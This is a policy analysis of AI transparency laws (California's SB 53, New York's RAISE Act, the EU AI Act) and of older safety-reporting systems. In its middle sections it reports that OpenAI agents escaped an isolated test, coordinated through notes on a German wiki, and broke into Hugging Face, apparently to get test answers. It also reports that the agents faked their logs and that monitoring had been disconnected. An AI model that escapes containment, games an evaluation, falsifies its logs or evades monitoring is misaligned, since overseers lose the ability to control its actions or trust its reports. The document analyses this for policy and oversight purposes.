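New York created a separate office and makes large developers pay for it. Repeal would save taxpayers little, which removes a common reason to close an office. The officials who run it would have a professional interest in keeping it, and companies that had already paid to comply might oppose repeal so that their rivals had to comply too. Governments still sometimes try to end reporting duties. In 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting.

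New York has already loosened its AI law, but it did so before any company was reporting under it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the amendment delayed enforcement and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Hochul had made the changes a condition of signing the bill. The New York case shows that politicians can soften a law before it starts, which is much easier than abolishing one after agencies and companies have organized their work around it.

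In 2026 the EU postponed a larger set of rules, the AI Act's substantive duties on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for compliance, while those that had waited for a delay saved some of that money.

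The EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force and stayed on schedule. This fits the view that reporting duties meet less resistance than strict rules, though a single case can't establish it. The Omnibus is also some evidence against the claim that rules adopted early are hard to change, because the EU agreed on a delay even though its laws need approval from both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. But postponing a duty that has not begun is a much smaller change than abolishing one that people rely on.

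### What repeal would leave behind

Repealing a mandate would not recall the documents already published under it. Once a developer has posted a framework or a risk summary, anyone can copy it, and rivals will keep anything useful they learned from it. A developer that notices a mistake can correct its own page but not the copies. The best protection is to redact sensitive details before publication, which SB 53 permits. But the developer must predict which details will prove dangerous, and a fact that seems harmless today could help an attacker with a better model next year.

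This irreversibility also has a benefit. Even if a legislature soon repealed the law, the public would keep the earlier reports, and researchers could compare them with whatever companies published afterwards. The reports would lose much of their value, however, as companies replaced the models they described.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that companies' promises are much easier to undo than the law, because a developer need only revise its framework. Suppose legislators decide in 2027 not to require safety tests because every large developer has promised to run them. If a developer dropped its promise in 2028, legislators would need months to pass the rule they had decided against. They would therefore be unwise to treat a promise as a lasting reason not to legislate.

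Repealing the law in one state would also leave the same duties in others, because New York and Illinois copied California's threshold and most of its definitions. If California repealed its law, large developers would still have to write frameworks for the other two states from 2027 and 2028, and would save only the cost of filing in California. The shared wording keeps compliance cheap, but it also gives each state less control over what developers have to do.

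### Updating the thresholds

Legislators may want to amend SB 53 more often than repeal it. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend any changes to the Legislature. It must consider new technology, the scientific literature and national and international standards, and consult interested groups. Its recommendations have no legal effect unless legislators pass a bill.

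Until September 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with the department's annual report. They kept control over which companies the law covers, but made the definition slower to change.

Tran thinks the reviews will let the law adapt promptly. The Reason Foundation is less confident that the department can persuade the Legislature to act. The foundation says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the computing power needed for the same performance. A fixed threshold would then miss equally capable models trained with less computing power, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

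If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that autumn, it would take effect in January 2028, as ordinary California bills do. That would be 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the foundation's estimate held, developers could by then match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model with less than a third of the computing power. But the largest developers use more computing power every year, so their newest models would probably remain covered. The gap in coverage would mostly affect smaller developers and companies that specialize in efficient training.

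Legislators can act without waiting for the report. New York chose a more flexible arrangement by letting its new office write rules on reporting, although the Legislature still controls the thresholds. An agency with such powers can correct mistakes more quickly, but it can also add duties that nobody voted for, which could raise the cost of a law that legislators passed because it was cheap.

### Can Washington take the choice away?

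Even if California keeps SB 53 easy to amend, Congress could displace it by passing a federal law. In 2025, House Republicans proposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Winter and Bullock opposed. Forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to drop it, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Senate leaders then offered a weaker version, which the Senate rejected. It would have provided $500 million a year to help states develop AI if they paused their own regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Senate Leaders Water Down 10-Year State AI Law Ban*.

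In November 2025, House leaders revived the idea by proposing to add a freeze on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order circulated that would create a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, according to the Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law*. Congress left the freeze out of the final defence bill.

In December 2025, President Trump signed the order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they believe impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Trump later issued a policy framework calling for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development". In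 April 2026, the firm's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a challenge.

The order does not cancel any state law. To cancel one, the federal government must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. In California, Newsom's office still proposed stricter rules after the order.

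Still, the threat reduces the value of waiting. In the earlier example with imperfect reports, the mandate was better than never regulating only if legislators acted on more than 56 percent of warnings. Suppose California's legislators would always act, but Congress might first take away their power to do so. The mandate would then be worse than never regulating if the chance of this exceeded about 44 percent. With perfect reports, the threshold would be 83 percent.

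The outcome would depend on what Congress overrode. If it left disclosure laws in place but barred states from setting safety standards, California would keep paying to collect information it could no longer use to write rules. If it replaced state reports with federal ones, the information might still be collected, but federal officials would decide what to do with it. SB 53 already allows part of this, since the state can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own.

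People who expect Congress to ban state AI rules can argue for adopting substantive rules now, because the rules would protect the public until Congress acted. That argument is weaker if strict state rules would make Congress more likely to intervene. California's legislators could not consistently object to preemption in principle, since SB 53 overrides regulation of frontier models by the state's cities and counties.

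Congress could also adopt SB 53 as the national standard, as some supporters hope. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, partly because it would be so hard to update. California's Legislature could adjust a threshold within a year, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree it should. The group therefore wants any federal version to let an agency decide which models and developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. Without that provision, a federal copy might cost companies no more than the original, but correcting its mistakes would require an act of Congress.

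## What have the mandates revealed so far?

A disclosure law is useful as a first step only if it gives legislators information they would otherwise lack. California is the first American state where this can be tested, because SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws. In February Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law faced a harder test that summer, when AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which SB 53 covers.

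### What companies have published

In 2025, Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press named five companies large enough for SB 53's main duties: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two of them released models on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic published a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI offered far fewer words and test results about its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. SB 53 sets no minimum length, and a longer report is not necessarily more candid. But a legislator would have struggled to tell which model was more dangerous, because each company assesses risk on its own scale.

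OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) still contained important news. OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological capabilities, as it had other recent models, and for the first time also treated a model as High in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's scale, this meant that the model might help cause significant damage through cyberattacks, especially if people automated it or used it widely. The card gave readers a relevant warning five months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

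The mandate is only partly responsible for that warning, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, long before SB 53. The law's clearest contribution was making the companies' promises enforceable.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking one of those promises, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

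OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

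The Midas Project was not satisfied. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

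Nobody outside OpenAI can easily settle the question about autonomy. A spokesperson for the California attorney general said the office could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public does not know whether any official has tried to.

The episode is still the best evidence that the published documents are useful, because an outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done and claim that the difference was illegal. The case also shows that a company risks little by making promises under this law. OpenAI wrote the rule and could have weakened it by publishing a new version with a justification, so a successful lawsuit would mostly have punished the company for skipping that step.

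### What the state has received

Much less is known about the reports that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not appear to have published a count. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register, California Agency Reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary of incidents and lists nothing filed so far.

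Legislators seem to know little more than the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed the bill and held a hearing on AI incidents in August 2026. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). She also called it "no secret" that no company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed.

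Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI did come from outside the government.

The emergency agency has at least gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on the study by Ziosi and colleagues while at the University of Oxford, has since joined the agency.

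### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The test was supposed to take place in an isolated environment without internet access, but the agents got out and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

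METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, later investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left notes for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, according to a letter from fifteen state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). None of the fifteen were from California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The letter cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It also described earlier warning signs, including notes that an agent had apparently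 left for future versions of itself and tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

The attorneys general based these claims on news reports and on what the two companies had published, so the letter contains allegations, not the findings of an investigation. Officials in fifteen states learned of the event from these public sources, and their main demand was that OpenAI preserve the documents that would let them find out more.

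The order of events matters for any incident-reporting law. Even if the attack had been reportable, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have started only after the victim had told federal investigators.

### Why California did not require a report

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident effectively require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these.

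The remaining clause covers deception, which was also the doubtful point in the invented break-in at the freight company. OpenAI's agents seem to have met most of its conditions by faking their activity logs during a hacking test, but it is unclear whether this deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test were nowhere near causing a disaster. An official could reply that hundreds of agents had escaped, cooperated to attack an outsider and hidden some of what they did, and that this is about as much warning as a developer could get before a disaster.

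The state responded before most of this evidence was public, since Snow testified on 10 August and METR and Redwood published their report late that month. A spokesperson for the office told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why faked logs fall outside the clause on deception.

OpenAI appears to have interpreted the law as the state did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require that models be monitored during training or evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security.

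The attack could still lead to a penalty, because the attorney general could sue if OpenAI failed to provide isolation or monitoring that it had promised in its framework. Pho reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the attack.

### What changed in September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to report more events in which nobody was hurt. In July 2025, the bill covered the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. On 5 September, legislators limited this to cases that caused injury or death, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's staff analysis lists the change among amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, and describes it as reducing "certain categories" of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

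Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said that the theft of a model's weights matters even before anyone is hurt, because someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival, said that the theft of weights should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities.

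It is hard to say who wanted the change. Wiener's communications director said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details less than two weeks later, and his staff said they could not answer questions about who had edited individual lines.

Some amendments narrowed the law, but its definition of a catastrophe became broader. According to an earlier staff analysis from the California Assembly, the bill once required more than 100 deaths. The final text lowers the threshold to 50 and also counts serious injuries. A disaster of either size would still be far worse than anything that happened in 2026.

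The amendments explain only part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The change that the San Francisco Public Press identified concerned model weights, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole OpenAI's. The attack would instead have had to qualify as a loss of control, and the staff analysis does not list which other categories legislators narrowed. The July text might therefore not have covered the attack either. But the amendments clearly made the law less likely to cover near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights.

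### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Pho he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to respond. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, but the bill's text mostly supports him.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. These events included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of a developer's technical or administrative controls. Both match what happened, since OpenAI had asked its agents to hack a test system, not another company, and its isolated environment did not contain them.

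OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not increase the risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties, because Hugging Face is not infrastructure like a power grid. However, the attack showed that the agents could escape and break into a well-defended organization, and those skills would also be useful against a power grid. If the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover, as seems likely, the company would probably have had to report the attack to the attorney general within 72 hours.

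The report would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it until Hugging Face had detected it. SB 1047 might have helped more if the company had been required to report the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack, but it has not published the details needed to judge whether that activity was serious enough to report.

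Calvin argued that SB 1047 would also have led to mandatory audits and extra precautions against loss of control. But with only one audit a year, an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environment before July. A former OpenAI employee told Pho that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by very roughly two years, a guess that assumes it would have survived lawsuits, lobbying and attempts at federal preemption.

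SB 1047 would have produced information about near misses that SB 53 leaves out. In 2024, eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical. Near-miss reporting is especially useful while a danger is still hypothetical, because people can learn from it before anyone is seriously harmed.

### How the public found out

Most public information about the incidents of 2026 came from sources that no AI law required to speak. The table sorts the main ones.

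| Source | What it revealed | Did an AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The intrusion into its systems, and later a technical timeline | No |
| OpenAI's public statements | That its own agents were responsible | No |
| Anthropic and Meta | Unauthorized access to other organizations by their models | No |
| METR and Redwood Research | The number of agents involved and the faked logs | No; OpenAI chose to let them in |
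| Independent researchers and Reuters | OpenAI agents' use of a German website | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex system card | High cyber capability five months before the attack | Yes, though OpenAI already published such cards |
| OpenAI's incident report to the European Commission | Unknown, because the report is confidential | Yes |
| Companies' replies to the Commission's questions | Unknown, because the replies are confidential | Yes |

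The German case shows how much can depend on luck. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a website that German developers edit together, as a bulletin board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The public learned of the activity in September, two months after it ended.

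Where companies did invite outsiders, they set the terms. METR and Redwood had access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which included just the last week of the agents' use of the German website. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Calvin praised their report but said that it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organization. Those failures are what a legislator deciding whether to require better safeguards would most want to know about.

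Rinehart, who would rather wait than legislate, could fairly point out that the public learned about the worst incidents without a mandate. Casper and colleagues could reply that it learned because a victim noticed, four people examined an obscure website, and OpenAI let investigators see part of its records. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about events that nobody outside the developer notices. If an agent escapes its test environment but reaches only the developer's own computers, there is no victim to call the FBI. A mandate could add most in those cases, but SB 53's definition leaves most of them out.

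The laws may also have encouraged some of the voluntary disclosures. A company that has to tell a European regulator about an incident has less reason to keep it from the public, and SB 53 punishes false statements about catastrophic risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and fear of exposure by journalists would have encouraged disclosure too.

### What the European Commission learned

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies' goodwill to examine the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Claude Mythos Preview without agreeing to let them test it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already tested Mythos directly, but by arrangement with Anthropic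 rather than under a disclosure law.

On 29 August, the Commission used its new power to demand information for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered their security, their use of independent evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and the content they had used for training. These companies had neither published the required summaries of that content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

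Other accounts, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), reported that more than 30 companies received requests about one subject or the other. If Mondaq is right, most of the requests were about copyright and had little to do with the summer's incidents. The Commission has not named the recipients, although some were Chinese. In October it was still reviewing their replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

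These requests are legally binding, and each sets a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power to question a company about its filings.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German website but declined to say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company reported the activity promptly or only after the independent researchers exposed it. The filing date would be the simplest evidence of whether the European mandate had revealed something new.

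On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained to reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which happened in Europe, and which models were involved. It had learned of some cases from the press.

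Europe's law has done better than California's in one respect. Its regulator did receive reports of these incidents, most likely because the law defines a serious incident more broadly. But the regulator still has to ask how many incidents there were, so it cannot yet use the reports to estimate how common they are. Some companies may have reported late or left cases out. Virkkunen offered another explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI's failure to notice the Hugging Face attack supports her explanation, and a wider duty to report would not capture events that the developer never detects.

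### What an empty report would mean

California's first annual summary may contain few incidents or none. The more often reportable events would happen if AI were dangerous, the more reassuring a low count would be.

The invented example from earlier put the probability that AI is severe at 20 percent. Suppose that the chance of an event serious enough to be reportable under SB 53 in a given year is 5 percent if AI is severe and 1 percent if it is mild, and that companies report every such event. A year without reports would lower the probability that AI is severe only to about 19.3 percent. A report would raise it to about 56 percent, but the chance of the state receiving one in a given year would be under 2 percent.

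Now suppose the law covered near misses, and the chance of at least one in a given year were 90 percent if AI risk is severe and 30 percent if it is mild. Legislators would learn something from either outcome, since a year without reports would lower the probability of severe risk to about 3.4 percent and a year with reports would raise it to about 43 percent.

At these invented rates, a year of incident reports alone would be worth about 0.36 to legislators in the example's units, compared with the mandate's burden of 2. SB 53's other disclosures, including companies' frameworks, system cards and summaries of internal risk, would have to make up the difference. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that these documents can contain real warnings, though as far as anyone knows, only a watchdog group used that card to challenge OpenAI.

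California may know more than the public record shows. The confidential summaries of internal risk could cover an unreleased model like the one in the July attack. If OpenAI assessed its agents in the spring, the Office of Emergency Services may have had a warning before they escaped. It may instead have received a summary too vague to alarm anyone, or nothing at all. Bauer-Kahan's remark in August suggests that the Legislature could not tell which of these had happened either.

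A detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone else repeat it, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials understood what they received. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI in February only because both the promise and the system card were public. Outsiders can't challenge a confidential summary that way, even if it is poor.

Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The annual summary due in January will not fill this gap. If every company interpreted the law as the office did in August, the state could accurately report no critical safety incidents for 2026.

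## What do older reporting systems show?

California has had one year of reports on frontier AI, which is too short a time to show whether reports lead to better rules. Governments have collected reports on other dangers for much longer. Five systems, covering aviation, automated cars, toxic chemicals, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, offer some evidence about what reports contain and whether they change rules.

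### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

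The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which is not a regulator. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report any unsafe event. NASA removes the names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the event was an accident or a crime.

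NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and about 100,000 a year shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The total has passed two million. Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers don't measure how common a mistake is. A rise in reports of runway confusion could mean that more pilots are confused or that more are willing to report it.

NASA cannot make rules, but it sends alerts to the FAA, airlines and airports, which have corrected confusing charts, signs and procedures. Binding rules that came mainly from the reports are harder to find. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential conversation and other distractions in the cockpit during critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing. NASA researchers had already studied distraction using pilots' reports, but the FAA was also responding to a 1974 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, whose crew had been chatting during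 the approach. The FAA could act much faster after a crash. Within a month of the accident in Virginia, it ordered airlines to install devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground.

In aviation, as in frontier AI, a near miss can teach people as much as a disaster. SB 53 leaves out most near misses. Aviation differs from AI, however, in that the FAA already had many rules. Pilots' reports helped it correct those rules and were not needed to show that aviation should have them. Pilots also had a personal reason to report, because it could help protect their licences, and engineers at AI companies have no licence to protect.

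### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Of the five cases, this one is most similar to SB 53, because the products are AI systems that change quickly and a small number of companies develop them.

The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Companies must report a crash if the technology was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone died or went to hospital. The reporting requirements are stricter for cars that drive themselves.

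NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) lists 106 reporting companies and estimates that they will file 9,574 reports a year. About 3,700 of these would be initial reports on crashes with driver assistance, and about 5,400 would be initial reports on crashes of self-driving cars. Most of the rest are updates. NHTSA assumes each report takes two hours, which comes to 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million in labour. With about 110 companies reporting in an average year, the cost is roughly $22,000 each.

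The estimated burden was 31,319 hours before an amendment that took effect in June 2025 reduced it. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, many of which they previously had to report within one day. NHTSA had found that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually telephoned about the worst crashes before filing. The amendment also added a damage threshold for minor crashes of self-driving cars and ended most duplicate reports, which had sometimes confused investigators.

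Companies no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they have nothing to report. This saves them work, but a company without crashes now looks the same as one that has stopped looking for them. SB 53 has the same weakness.

The reports are also a poor guide to which cars are safest. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that many driver-assistance systems record little about a crash. Their manufacturers may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. For the same reason, an AI company that monitors its agents closely could look less safe than a rival that monitors less.

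Cruise, a driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, filed a false report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car failed to detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over and dragged her more than 20 feet. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says that Cruise employees did not mention the dragging in a call with NHTSA the next morning, and that a technical fault kept NHTSA from seeing the part of the video that showed it. Cruise's written report that afternoon left it out, as did a second report ten days after the crash.

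NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a full copy of the video, which it had requested from Cruise. Without the video, it might have gone on believing the written reports. Cruise paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in November 2024, agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also amended its reports on four other crashes.

In August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had filed some crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 reports that might have been late. NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but that the company might never have reported. Tesla faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related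 series of failures.

NHTSA could use the reports immediately because it already had the power to order recalls of defective vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention, after NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot. Some of those crashes happened before the reporting order, so the recall cannot be credited entirely to the order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also acted without a new rule, suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash in San Francisco.

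New rules have come much more slowly. Five years after the reporting order, the United States still had no federal standard for how well a self-driving car must drive. A planned regulation listed by the Office of Management and Budget would begin by asking the public how to measure this. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). If the standards wait for that project to finish, they will arrive at least eight years after the order. Meanwhile, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to sell rides in cars that do not meet some existing standards.

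Crashes probably helped to put standards on the agenda. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described the federal government's work on new requirements as an attempt to address mishaps. But some of the most worrying mishaps were not crashes. In a July 2026 letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, for example by blocking ambulances. The order doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, much as SB 53 usually doesn't cover a rogue agent that injures nobody.

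Crash reporting is only a partial guide to AI. Police, bystanders and the injured can report a crash, but often only the developer can see what an AI agent did inside the company's network. Cars also crash often enough for investigators to notice patterns, while the disasters SB 53 defines may not happen more than once.

### Factories' toxic releases

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following summer, a leak from the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made American factories report every year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The original law set no limit on the releases.

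About 20,000 facilities report in a typical year. The first reports, for 1987, showed that facilities released well over two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air alone. Newspapers published lists of the worst polluters. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day EPA first released the figures. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

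Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The size of the real decline is still in dispute, because factories mostly estimate their releases and can change the method. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from air-quality monitors and found that the large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' figures also suggested inaccurate reporting.

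Thresholds caused another problem, because a factory can stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a set amount. Its releases then disappear from the inventory even if they continue. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts. Developers that fall below SB 53's computing threshold could also drop out of its reports.

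Other causes contributed to the real reductions. Factories faced new air-pollution rules in the 1990s, some production moved abroad, and EPA ran a voluntary programme that asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals. There is no comparable country without an inventory against which to measure the effect of publicity alone.

The inventory helped bring about a substantive rule. In the twenty years before 1990, EPA had set limits on only seven hazardous air pollutants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act listed 189 and required EPA to set technology-based standards for the industries that emitted them. Supporters of the amendments used the inventory's totals to argue that the old approach had failed. But President George H. W. Bush had promised cleaner air before EPA published the figures, and Congress was already under pressure to deal with acid rain, so some law would probably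 have passed anyway.

For AI policy, the main difference is what companies reported. Journalists could rank companies without understanding chemistry because a pound of benzene from one factory can be compared with a pound from another. System cards can't be ranked that way because each AI company uses its own scale. The inventory is also public, whereas under SB 53 critics could shame a company only over its published frameworks and system cards.

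### Greenhouse gases

Congress told EPA in late 2007 to collect reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and EPA issued the rule in 2009. Facilities in most of the industries it covers must report if they emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases must report as well. According to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), about 8,200 large emitters now report, and EPA used their data in its national inventory of emissions.

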